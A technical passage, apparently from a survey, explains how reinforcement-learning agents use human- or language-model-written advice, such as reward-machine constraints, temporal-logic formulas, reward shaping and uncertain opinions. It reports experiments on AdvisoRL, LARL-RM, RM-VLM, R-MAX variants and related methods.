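Suppose the agent in the office has stored two traces. In one it visited b, d and c and received 0, 0 and 100. In the other it visited b and c and received 0 and −50. Without advice, a machine with two states can reproduce both traces. One such machine moves to its second state on d and then gives 100 for c, so it would also reward an agent that skipped b.

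The advice "b must occur" rules this machine out, because d followed by c would earn 100 before the DFA has read b. No other two-state machine works either. Every three-state machine that fits moves forward on b, moves forward again on d, and ignores a d that comes before b. Two traces and one piece of advice have thus produced most of the correct order, but the rest is still a guess. For example, the solver may return a machine that treats a second b like a d, and correcting that will take another counterexample.

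### Counting what advice rules out

A small example shows how much a single piece of advice can exclude. The task has three labels, b, c and d, and each trace contains one or two labels, which gives 3 traces of length one and 9 of length two, or 12 in all. Each trace may or may not earn a positive reward, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to mark which traces may be rewarded.

Six of the traces contain b: b, bb, bc, bd, cb and db. The advice "b must occur" rules out a positive reward for the other six, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. To learn the same thing from experience, the agent would need at least four episodes (cc, cd, dc and dd), since in each one the agent also sees the reward for the first label.

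However, if the true rewarded trace is d then c, all 64 remaining possibilities are wrong, and no amount of data can fix that while the advice stays in place. AdvisoRL deletes the advice when the agent visits d and then c and receives the reward, which restores all 4,096 possibilities. The trace settles two of the twelve marks, for d and for dc, so 1,024 possibilities remain, including the right one.

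*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) describes a learner that cannot correct wrong advice in this way. It builds an automaton by asking a teacher whether sequences belong to a target set. A person can supply rules stating that certain sequences are equivalent, for example that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. The learner then needs fewer queries because it can infer some answers from the rules. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent it from learning the target. A wrong rule does more damage here than in AdvisoRL because the learner relies on the rule instead of asking the question that would have exposed the error.

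### Results in the office

Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL in the office with a longer task, in which the agent had to visit b, then d, then b again and finally g. All the advice had the form "eventually this, then eventually that". They ran each version 30 times:

| Advice | Training steps to an optimal policy (median) | Seconds spent inferring machines (median) | Machines inferred (mean) |
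|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149 | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Full advice cut training steps by about 69% and inference time by more than 99%. The gains came mostly from the early parts of the order. Knowing that b must occur saved 147,000 steps, while adding the final g to an otherwise complete order saved only 1,500. At least in this task, a person who knows how the order begins but not how it ends can apparently still help a great deal.

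When the advice was only that g must occur, the agent needed fewer training steps than with no advice, but the solver took longer. Neider and colleagues suggest that naming the end goal without the steps before it may be counterproductive, because they saw the algorithm store many more traces.

All these runs used correct advice, written by people who knew the task. Neider and colleagues also tried incorrect advice and report that AdvisoRL quickly eliminated it and reached an optimal policy. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much the wrong advice slowed learning.

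We should expect wrong advice to be eliminated quickly in a task like this one. Only one order of visits earns the main reward, so the first success refutes any advice that rejects that order. Wrong advice can last much longer when there are several ways to succeed. If the agent could also earn 100 by visiting e and then c, the advice "b must occur" would be wrong, but an agent that had already learned the route through b, d and c might rarely try the other route.

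### The taxi and the missing memory

The second test used a taxi on a grid with four boarding locations, A to D. A passenger always waited at A, and the taxi had to take the passenger to B. There were two labels for each location, one for when the taxi stood there with the passenger waiting on the spot and one for when it stood there with the spot empty. A successful trip produced four labels in order:

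| Label | Event |
|---|---|
| e | the taxi reaches A, where the passenger is waiting |
| a | the taxi picks up the passenger, so A is now empty |
| b | the taxi reaches B, which is empty |
| f | the taxi drops off the passenger at B |

Neider and colleagues tested an agent with no advice, with advice that a single event must occur (e, a, b, or f, each tested separately), and with the full order e, a, b, f. The agent reached the optimal reward only when advised that a must occur or when given the full order.

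Without advice, the solver's first machine gave a reward of 1 for f. This machine was correct, because f occurs exactly when the taxi succeeds. No counterexample appeared, so the algorithm never built another machine. But the agent could see only its own cell and the machine's state. Neither showed whether the passenger was in the taxi, so the agent could not learn to drive to A and then to B.

The advice "a must occur" forced the solver to add a state that the machine enters at the pickup, which gave the agent the memory it lacked. No other single label provides that memory, because e occurs before the pickup, b also occurs when an empty taxi drives over B, and f adds nothing to the machine the solver had already found.

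The advice did not clarify the goal. In this taxi world, f can only happen after a, so the machines with and without the extra state give the same reward for every trip that can occur. The advice helped only because the solver's constraints also covered impossible sequences. If they had covered only possible ones, the smaller machine would have satisfied the advice, and the solver would have kept it.

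### What the convergence theorem requires

Neider and colleagues prove that AdvisoRL almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit if each episode lasts at least m steps, where

m = max{2|M| · (|A| + 1) · n, |M| · (|A| + 1)²}.

Here |M| is the number of states in the environment, |A| is the number of states in the true reward machine, and n is the size of the largest advice DFA. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, and "in the limit" means the theorem gives no time bound.

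The argument has four steps, which a later paper on language-model advice sets out in full:

1. If a DFA is wrong, a fairly short trace exposes it. We can follow the true reward machine, the DFA and the environment together. Any trace longer than the number of their combined states must pass through the same combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter trace that still exposes the error.
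2. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, it will eventually produce every trace that is possible within an episode. Each wrong DFA therefore goes, and the set of DFAs stops changing.
3. From then on the true machine satisfies every constraint, so the smallest hypothesis is never larger than the true machine. There are only finitely many machines of that size, and a refuted one can't return, so the hypothesis also stops changing.
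4. If the final hypothesis disagreed with the true machine on any possible trace, a short trace would reveal the difference. Since none does, the hypothesis is correct, and ordinary Q-learning converges on an optimal policy.

The episode length is difficult to check in advance. For an office of 108 cells, a true machine with four states and a two-state DFA, m is the larger of 2,160 and 2,700, far more than a successful visit to b, d and c would take. Episodes of that length are sufficient, but shorter ones may also work. To calculate m, a designer must know the size of the true reward machine, which the algorithm is supposed to discover. A safe upper estimate of that size would also work, but it would make the episodes longer.

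Although the theorem still holds, the agent may also take far too long to visit every relevant trace. JIRP's agents usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. Suppose an agent acts randomly 10% of the time and has four actions, so it picks any particular action that doesn't look best with probability 0.025. A counterexample that requires ten such moves in a row will occur in about one of every 10¹⁶ attempts.

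An agent can look for informative traces instead of waiting for them. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with two sets of estimates, one for earning reward and one for producing label sequences that would answer an open question about the reward machine. The algorithm takes no advice, but the same method could test advice, for instance by having the agent reach c without passing b.

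Finally, the theorem assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that the detector for b misses one visit in a hundred. After about a hundred successes, on average, the agent will receive the full reward with no b in its trace, and AdvisoRL will permanently delete the correct advice "b must occur". The solver must also fit the faulty trace. If an earlier trace shows a penalty of 50 for d followed by c, the solver must now find a machine that also gives a reward of 100 for the same events. That machine may tell the two traces apart by an accidental difference, such as the number of blank cells on the way. If the two label sequences are identical, no machine fits and the search never ends.

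Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines share this weakness, since they assume perfect detection and detection errors lead them to incorrect machines. Parac and colleagues' own algorithm, Prob-IRM, keeps probabilities instead. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) adapts JIRP to an agent that is uncertain about the labels.

Noisy rewards cause similar trouble. If c gives a reward of 99.7 on one visit and 100.2 on the next, each reward contradicts the hypothesis built from the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proposes a version that tolerates such variation. It requires a known bound on the noise, such as a sensor's stated error tolerance, and the noise must not completely hide the difference between two rewards.

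Another reason the theorem does not apply to the taxi task is that its proof assumes the next state of the environment depends only on the current state and action. In the taxi task, the result of a drop-off also depends on whether the passenger is aboard, which the agent's state leaves out. The failure without advice is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a correct reward machine does not guarantee a good policy.

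### Advice that no trace can refute

AdvisoRL deletes a DFA only when the DFA rejects a trace that earned a positive reward, so it never deletes one for accepting too much. A DFA that accepts every sequence, for example, is kept no matter how long training lasts.

Suppose a person believes that reaching b is the whole task and writes "eventually b", but the real task is b, then d, then c. Every rewarded trace contains b, so the agent keeps the DFA. This doesn't harm the agent's learning, because permissive advice excludes few hypotheses and the agent can still learn the rest of the order from the rewards. The person may be misled, though, if they think their belief is confirmed because the agent kept the DFA, which shows only that every success so far included b.

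This happens because the person meant that b was sufficient for a reward, while in AdvisoRL the DFA means that b is necessary. Neider and colleagues mention a possible extension in which advice could require a positive reward for certain sequences. With that extension, the first visit to b that earned no reward would refute the person's belief.

Incorrect advice can also persist because the environment never produces a trace that would refute it. If the only corridor to c runs through a, no trace can refute the advice "a must occur", and the learned machine may include a as a condition. The theorem covers only traces possible in the training environment. If a second corridor to c were added, the agent could make a needless detour through a, unlike in the earlier coffee example, where a second entrance exposed a missing step.

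### When the reward itself is wrong

When an agent earns a positive reward for a sequence that the advice rejects, either the advice or the reward is wrong. AdvisoRL always treats the advice as wrong, because it assumes that every observed reward is correct.

Suppose a programming error makes the office environment give a reward of 100 for visiting d and then c, whether or not the agent has been to b. The person giving the advice knows that the agent must visit b, perhaps to collect the document it has to deliver. Their advice, "b must occur", correctly describes the intended goal. But the first time the agent skips b and still receives 100, AdvisoRL deletes the advice. It then learns a machine that does not depend on b and a policy that does not deliver the document.

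By the theorem's standard, this is a success, because the policy is optimal for the "true reward machine". That term refers to the machine behind the rewards the environment gives, whether or not they match what anyone intended. Advice of this kind can help an agent find the rewarded behaviour sooner, but it cannot repair a badly chosen reward, so the agent's final goal is no more faithful to what was intended than that reward is.

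Letting the reward override the advice is reasonable when the reward is more trustworthy than the person's memory of the task. A game's score, for example, is usually a more reliable guide to the rules than a player's memory. Overriding the advice is less reasonable when someone wrote the reward by hand as a rough measure of what they wanted, because the deleted advice may have been the best evidence of a mistake in the reward.

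A conflict between the advice and the reward is useful information whichever of them is wrong. AdvisoRL deletes a DFA without telling the person, but at that point it has a specific trace that earned a reward against the person's expectations. A designer could have the program show the person that trace and ask whether the advice or the reward is wrong before it deletes anything. This small change to the algorithm would help check the reward, but it would catch only errors that the advice covers, and only after the agent has exploited one.

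### Advice written by a language model

Writing even a partial automaton takes some expertise. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) have a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, write it. Their algorithm, LARL-RM, otherwise follows AdvisoRL closely.

In one example, a car must drive through intersections when the light is green and no other cars or pedestrians are in the way. Prompted to answer as an expert in American traffic rules, the model first explains step by step how to make a right turn. In response to a second prompt, it matches those steps to the labels and actions available in the simulation. In response to a third, it gives the states and transitions, which the program assembles into a DFA.

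If the car earns a positive reward for a sequence that the DFA rejects, LARL-RM adds the sequence to the prompt and asks the model for a new DFA. A fixed *query budget* limits how often it can do this. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm can continue learning without advice.

In one of the two case studies, the car had to reach intersection b safely by any route, but the model's DFA also required it to pass through intersection J. This is a natural mistake in advice, since J lay on one sensible route. When a reward contradicted the DFA, the model produced a new DFA that required only a safe arrival at b.

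Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that LARL-RM sped up convergence by 30%. The evidence is weaker than for AdvisoRL, because the results are averages over 5 runs instead of 30 and both case studies use versions of the same simulated driving task. The advice was also easier to give than a full description of the task.

They did, however, measure what happens when bad advice is not revised. In the *open-loop* version, the algorithm does not query the model again after a counterexample. With a compatible DFA, this version still learned faster than an agent with no advice, but in the first case study it learned more slowly than that agent when the DFA was incompatible. The *closed-loop* version, which does query the model again, recovered and outperformed the agent with no advice. Bad advice can therefore slow learning even when the rewards eventually overrule it. *Human-Allied Relational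 Reinforcement Learning* reports a related effect with fixed advice. In a simple game, agents recovered all three target rules with either prior advice or extra shaping rewards, but only two with both.

The convergence proof carries over to LARL-RM even if every answer from the language model is wrong, because the budget allows only a finite number of DFAs and counterexamples eventually remove the incompatible ones. The necessary episode length now depends on the size of the largest DFA that the model will write, which is unknown beforehand.

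The proof covers the agent's final policy but establishes little about the quality of the advice. After a counterexample, a model can most easily produce an acceptable DFA by making it more permissive. A DFA that accepted every sequence would pass the only test LARL-RM applies but contain no information about the task. A person reading the final DFA would need to check which sequences it still rules out, as well as whether it passed the test.

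### Successors without a correcting reward

By the time LARL-RM appeared at the American Control Conference in 2025, foundation models could write complete reward machines. Newer systems tend to use those machines as rewards instead of testing them against a reward. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the machine's rewards to the environment's, so a disagreement between the two changes the total reward but does not trigger a revision of the machine.

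*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the agent without the environment's reward. A language model reads the task descriptions, lists the labels they require and writes a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model then identifies which labels apply to each image the agent sees, and the reward machine computes the training reward from these labels.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a language model to generate ten machines for each of 12 tasks and compared them with machines written by experts. Of these 120 machines, 114 gave the same result as the expert's machine on every trace. The other six were malformed, which is the better kind of failure because a program can detect it. When they gave the model the experts' list of labels, all 120 matched.

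The task descriptions behind these impressive figures left little to guess. One was "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle." The model had to translate a complete goal, whereas the advice in AdvisoRL covers only part of one. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also trained the agents with the experts' machines, so their success rates measure the effect of the labels and the learning method, not of errors in the generated machines.

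Label errors greatly reduced success on one of the robot tasks, in which the arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. Agents succeeded 53% of the time with the vision model's labels and 97% with correct ones. This was the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, and those were the labels it got wrong most often.

This system also uses structural knowledge to correct the observations. The machine can include physical conditions, for example that the arm must unlock a drawer before opening it. If the vision model wrongly detects an open drawer while the drawer is still locked, the machine does not advance. As in Prob-IRM, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state, but the calculation also accounts for which labels are plausible in that state. On a task that involved opening a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 59% of the time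 when they treated every label as correct and 98% of the time with these corrections, the same as with perfect labels.

Such corrections require a reward that comes from somewhere other than the advice. AdvisoRL has such a reward and can use it to detect wrong advice, but an agent trained on RM-VLM's reward has no such evidence. If the generated machine were well formed but left out a step, the agent would learn to skip that step, and its training rewards would not reveal the error.

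## Temporal-logic advice that guides exploration

The advice in AdvisoRL limits the reward machines the algorithm considers. Advice can instead leave the goal unchanged and affect only the order in which the agent tries things. Wrong advice should then slow the agent down without changing the final result, but in practice training often stops before the reward has had its full effect.

### Turning a formula into a direction

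The 2018 paper on advice by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses a grid world with keys, doors, walls and nails. Each move costs 1, a move onto a nail costs 10, and reaching the red door with the key earns 1,000 and ends the episode. A person might advise the agent to get the key, then go to the door, and always avoid nails:

◇(at(key) ∧ ◯◇at(door)) ∧ □¬at(nail)

A program translates this formula into small automata, one for each half, because a single automaton for the whole formula could be very large. These automata are nondeterministic, so they can be in several states at once. The key-and-door automaton starts in state u0. When the agent reaches the key, the automaton enters u1 but also remains in u0, and it enters its accepting state when the agent then reaches the door. The nail automaton has no transition for a step onto a nail, so such a step leaves it with no state. The algorithm then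 restores the automaton's previous state so that the automaton still steers the agent away from nails after a mistake.

The agent also needs to know which moves lead towards a key. A person supplies this as a *background function*, which estimates how many more moves the agent will need to make something true if it takes a given action now. In the grid world, the estimate is the distance to the object in rows and columns, minus 1 if the action points towards the object and plus 1 if it does not. For an agent three cells to the left of the key, "right" gets an estimate of 2 and every other action gets 4, even if there is a wall in the way. The function takes the larger estimate for two conditions joined by "and", and the smaller for two joined by "or".

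The algorithm applies these estimates to two formulas that it builds from the current states of the automata:

- The *guidance formula* lists the conditions that would move an automaton closer to acceptance, joined by "or". Before the agent has the key, the key-and-door automaton contributes at(key). Afterwards it contributes "at(key) or at(door)", because it is in both u0 and u1.
- The *warning formula* is true if every automaton has a transition to follow. If the background function predicts that an action will make it false, as a step onto a nail would, the algorithm puts that action on a list to avoid.

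The learning algorithm is a variant of R-MAX, which builds a model of the environment and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough earns the maximum reward. Ordinary R-MAX therefore heads for the nearest such action, while the advised version heads for the one with the lowest guidance estimate, skipping any on the list of actions to avoid. If every such action it can reach is on that list, it takes one anyway. The advice never changes the rewards or the model.

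### A guarantee for deterministic worlds

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that if an action always has the same result in a given state, the agent finds an optimal policy whenever it trains for at least some finite number of steps N₀, whatever advice it receives. The agent needs to try each action only once in a state to learn what it does there. It keeps heading for untried actions as long as it can reach any, and the advice affects only the order in which it tries them. Eventually it has a complete model of everything it can reach and can calculate the best policy from it.

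The theorem does not cover worlds with random outcomes, such as the office in which the agent sometimes slips. An earlier version of the work, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, stated that the agent would converge to a near-optimal policy in such worlds too. The 2018 paper describes this only as an expected result that needs further investigation. The expectation seems reasonable, since ordinary R-MAX has a similar guarantee and the advice still changes only the order of exploration.

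The proof depends on the agent eventually trying every action, including those the advice warns against. Advice to avoid holes therefore postpones falls but does not prevent them. If a single fall would be unacceptable, the designer needs a shield.

### Nails, holes and a distant door

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a 25-by-50 grid with one key, one door and many nails. They ran 20 trials for each piece of advice and measured the agent's best current policy every 100 training steps. With the advice to get the key and then go to the door, the agent quickly found a policy that followed the advice and then slowly improved it until it was optimal. The agent also recovered from deliberately misleading advice to step on every nail, although its early policies were worse.

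Without advice, the agent did poorly at first but reached the optimal policy sooner than agents given the correct advice to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door. Ordinary R-MAX explores whatever is nearby, which is an efficient way to learn the whole environment. An advised agent heads for the places that look most promising and may have to cross areas it has already explored to reach them. Good advice can therefore help an agent find a decent policy early but make it take longer to find the best one.

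The second test used ten random maps, each with four 25-by-25 rooms in a row and the final door at the far end. Every cell had a one-in-nine chance of being a hole, which would put about 69 holes in each room. Falling into one cost 1,000 and ended the episode. Each room also had a key and three cookies, worth 10 each. The agents trained for 50,000 steps, with five trials per map:

| Advice | Result |
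|---|---|
| none | the agent never reached the last door |
| get each key, then go to a door | the agent always fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| avoid nails and holes | better than either of the above |
| both of these, with or without "get all the cookies" | the best results |

The convergence theorem has little bearing on this test. Cookies disappear when the agent eats them, so its state has to record which of the 12 are left, and there are 4,096 possible combinations. The agent can also stand on nearly 2,000 cells and take four actions in each, so a complete model would require tens of millions of attempts. After 50,000 steps, an agent's policy depends mostly on where the advice has led it.

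Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the first test to argue against hard constraints. The first policy the agent found with the key-and-door advice satisfied the formula in the fewest possible steps, but it crossed nails and so earned less reward than the best policy. Each nail reduces the reward by 9 more than an ordinary step does. If the quickest route crosses five nails and a route that avoids them all is 12 steps longer, the longer route earns 33 more reward. An agent required only to satisfy the formula as quickly as possible would never switch to the longer route.

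The loss in this example comes from treating the formula as the whole objective. The best policy also gets the key and then goes to the door, so a constraint that only excluded other behaviour would still allow it. A shield enforcing "always avoid nails", however, would force a detour, as in the office, and here the agent would lose reward whenever the detour took more than nine extra steps.

### Rewards that cancel out

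R-MAX can use its model to plan a route to a promising place, but many learning algorithms have no model. A designer can guide those algorithms by adding small rewards for progress, a technique called *reward shaping*, but careless shaping changes the goal. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm added an intuitive reward for an agent learning to ride a bicycle, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

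In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

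The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything between the two ends cancels, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer gives every final state a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. From any starting state, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

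The same calculation closes the loophole in ARM-FM's UnlockPickup machine, where an agent could gain a net 0.001 by picking up a key and dropping it. If having the key has potential 0.1 and not having it has potential 0, picking it up gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Dropping it one step later gives −0.1, or −0.099 after discounting, so the two rewards cancel exactly.

The last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), can cause trouble if it does not vanish. Bagatella and colleagues derive a potential from the automaton for an LTL formula, such as the one for their farming robot. Their discount applies only when the robot completes a round, so a robot that stops completing rounds can keep a bonus for being close to success. Their consistency result therefore covers only policies whose accumulated discount shrinks to zero. Here the formula is itself the goal, so the shaping helps the agent pursue the formula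 but cannot reveal that the formula is wrong.

### A formula that the best policy may break

Jiang and colleagues build the potential from an LTL formula that serves only as advice. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward for finding rubbish. Rubbish tends to appear near people, so the advice is "always keep the human visible". A robot that always followed this advice might let rubbish pile up elsewhere.

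The program first finds every state-action pair from which there is no chance of breaking the formula. An action that keeps the human in view now may not qualify, because the human could step into a side room on the next move. Safe pairs get a constant potential, such as 1, and all others get a lower one, such as the negative of the distance to the nearest safe state. The person giving the advice does not need to know how large the task's own rewards are.

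The robot works indefinitely, so Jiang and colleagues use the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. The extra rewards over n steps add up to the last potential minus the first. This difference divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the shaping does not change a policy's long-run average reward.

With this potential, the agent learns Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the true long-term value of an action. Because Φ depends on the action as well as the state, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. Jiang and colleagues prove that this recovers the best policy if the learned values are correct, but they do not prove that a neural network will learn those values.

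They compared shaping with ordinary learning and with a shield that enforced the same formula:

| Task and advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning: stay in the kitchen | the shield did well from the start and shaping soon caught up | the shielded robot never found the rubbish in the corridor, while the shaped one learned to sweep there too |
| Cleaning: keep the human visible | the shield did best | the shielded robot followed the human and missed the corridor, while the shaped one was not held back |
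| Balancing a pole on a cart: stay within a given range | both methods helped greatly | the shield, given too narrow a range, earned less than shaping |

In Jiang and colleagues' cleaning tasks, averaged over 100 runs, the shaped robot also learned faster at first than one without advice, even when the advice was imperfect. But all the imperfect advice was partly right. The kitchen did need cleaning, and the range for the cart was only slightly too narrow. They leave for future work the case of advice designed to hinder learning.

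"Imperfect" here means only that the formula conflicts with the reward. As with AdvisoRL, if the reward is wrong, the agent learns to break a rule that mattered, and a shield would be the better choice.

### When training stops early

All these guarantees are about the end of learning. If the value estimates in Jiang and colleagues' method all start at 0, adding the potential back makes the agent initially choose whatever the advice recommends.

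Suppose the recommended action has a true value of 5 and a potential of 1, while a better action has a true value of 5.5 and a potential of 0. The agent has to learn the values 4 and 5.5. If both estimates start at 0 and have moved a fraction f of the way to these values, the agent compares 4f + 1 with 5.5f. It prefers the better action only when f is above 2/3. With a potential of 2 for the recommended action, f would have to exceed 0.8. Stronger advice therefore takes longer to overcome, and this may take even longer in practice because the agent rarely tries the action it currently considers worse.

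In R-MAX, the advice affects early policies indirectly. The agent computes its policy without the advice, but it can plan only with the parts of the map that it knows. For example, an agent that has spent its training visiting nails may know only routes that cross them.

Longer training can remove the effect of bad advice, at least in simple tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes agents that started from advice of varying quality, handwritten to imitate the faults of language models' advice. The worst advice was based only on the cell directly ahead and might have the agent try the door before fetching the key. In the two easier of the three tasks, agents with good and bad advice earned similar returns within a million steps.

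Some kinds of advice stay in the system after training. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds a language model's hints to the agent's observations, and the agent learns how much to rely on them. This constrains the agent less than forcing it to follow the hints, but the trained policy still takes them as input, so a change in their quality could change the agent's behaviour.

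### Advice with a stated uncertainty

People are often unsure of their advice, but a formula can't express that uncertainty. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) let an advisor rate a grid cell from −2 (bad) to +2 (good) and attach an uncertainty between 0 and 1. This advice concerns single cells rather than sequences of events, but like temporal-logic advice, it guides exploration without changing the reward.

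They turn each rating into an *opinion* with three parts, belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A rating of −2 with u = 0.5 gives b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. At the start, the agent chooses each of its four moves with probability 0.25, which corresponds to b = 0.25, d = 0.75 and u = 0. To combine the two opinions, the method calculates how far they agree and how far they conflict:

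- agreement = b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂ = 0.125
- conflict = b₁d₂ + b₂d₁ = 0.125
- new belief = agreement / (1 − conflict) = 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 0.143

After rescaling so that the four probabilities add up to 1, the agent moves towards the bad cell with probability 0.16 and in each other direction with probability 0.28. The same formulas give a probability of moving towards the bad cell of about 0.22 for u = 0.8 and 0.08 for u = 0.2. For u = 0 the probability is 0, so completely certain negative advice is in effect a constraint, and the agent could never discover that the advice was wrong because it would never make the move.

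Dagenais and David tested the method on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where a fifth of the cells are holes and only the goal gives a reward, of 1. In a follow-up paper, Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, applied it to software engineering, but tested it on the same kind of lake. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 10,000 training episodes, averaged over 30 runs, when one person rated 10% or 5% of the cells:

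| Stated uncertainty | 2024, 10% of cells | 2024, 5% of cells | 2025, 10% of cells | 2025, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 1,126 | 1,109 |
| no advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |

A few confident ratings made a very large difference. The 2025 paper found statistically significant gains only when uncertainty (u) was 0.4 or less. In one case, where an artificial advisor rated only the holes and the goal with u = 0.8, the advised agent had 524 successes, slightly fewer than the unadvised agent.

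The table shows that correct advice helps more when it has more weight. The experiments do not test whether stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice, because the single advisor knew the whole map and Dagenais and David varied u without making the ratings less accurate. To show that honest uncertainty is useful, an experiment would need ratings that are wrong more often when u is high.

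In a more realistic test in the 2024 paper, two advisors each rated 10% of the cells, and their ratings were more uncertain for cells farther away from them. The agent succeeded 7,552 times with one advisor at the start and the other at the goal, compared with 4,925 times when the advisors were in the other two corners.

An agent can also use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for advice. In a block-stacking task in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that asked an expert for help when it was unsure what to do consistently received more reward than an agent without advice.

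Including uncertainty in the reward can change the goal. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for satisfying an LTL formula but subtracted a penalty when a detector was unsure that a label applied. One formula required the agent to visit either of two corners once. The two corners were worth the same, but the detector for one of them was never more than 87% confident, and the agent learned to go to the other. This preference makes sense if the person needs to verify the visit, but the formula did not contain it.

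### Temporal advice learned from demonstrations

A program can sometimes extract a formula from examples, so nobody has to write it. *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning* (Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli, workshop paper, July 2026) does this for a simulated rover that collects rocks. The rover earns 20 points for taking a good rock, loses 20 for taking a worthless one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock before taking it, but the reading depends on distance and may be wrong.

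For each action, the program looked for the shortest temporal rule that was true of high-scoring runs and false of low-scoring ones. It then converted the rules into automata. When the rover explores, it is more likely to choose actions that bring an automaton closer to acceptance. The advice also adjusts the value estimates when the rover is not exploring, but this effect fades as the exploration rate falls.

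Skaisgiris and colleagues tested the rover on grids of 5, 10 and 15 cells a side, with five maps and eight runs per map. Agents with temporal advice learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents without advice. The advantage was greatest on the larger grids, where agents without advice did not reach the optimum. Rules learned on small maps also worked on large ones. Advice that ignored time and advice to persist with an action both made agents do worse than no advice. Both kinds had helped planning programs in earlier work, so advice that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

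The rules are readable but not always informative. One is "never check a rock from a distance", which accurately describes the expert. Another is "if a rock at a distance will eventually be checked, then always move down". The expert never checked rocks from a distance, so this rule is true of every expert run no matter when the rover moved down. It scored 100% on held-out runs because it separates good runs from bad ones by whether the rover checked a rock from a distance. Someone who read only the score might conclude that the program had learned when the rover should move down.

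### The price of trust

A convergence theorem does not account for what the agent loses before it converges. That loss matters when the agent has only one attempt, and computer scientists have studied it in the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how many days the trip will last. If the skier rents for B − 1 days and then buys, the total cost is always less than twice the lowest possible cost. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee.

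Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, work first presented in 2018, give the skier a prediction of the length of the trip. A skier who simply believes it pays the minimum if it is right. If it is wrong, the loss has no limit, because the skier may keep renting through a trip that never seems to end. Their rule uses a trust parameter k between 0 and 1, where a smaller k means more trust:

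- If the prediction is at least B days, buy on day kB.
- If it is shorter, buy on day B/k.

The cost is then at most (1 + k) times the minimum if the prediction is right, and at most (1 + 1/k) times the minimum however wrong the prediction is.

Suppose B = 100, k = 0.5, and the prediction is for a long trip. The skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of 149. This is 1.49 times the minimum of 100 if the trip is long, and 2.98 times the minimum of 50 if it ends on day 50. If the prediction is for a short trip, the skier rents for 199 days before buying, and in the worst case pays 299 instead of 100.

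| k | Limit if the prediction is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

We can use these limits to estimate how reliable advice must be. If the prediction is right with probability p, the probability-weighted average of the two limits is below 2 when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 67% for k = 0.5 and 91% for k = 0.1. The estimate is rough because it assumes the worst case each time, and Kumar and colleagues also prove that small errors in the prediction raise the cost only a little. Choosing the day of purchase at random gives better limits. For B = 100 and k = 0.5, the limits on the average cost are about 1.27 and 2.61.

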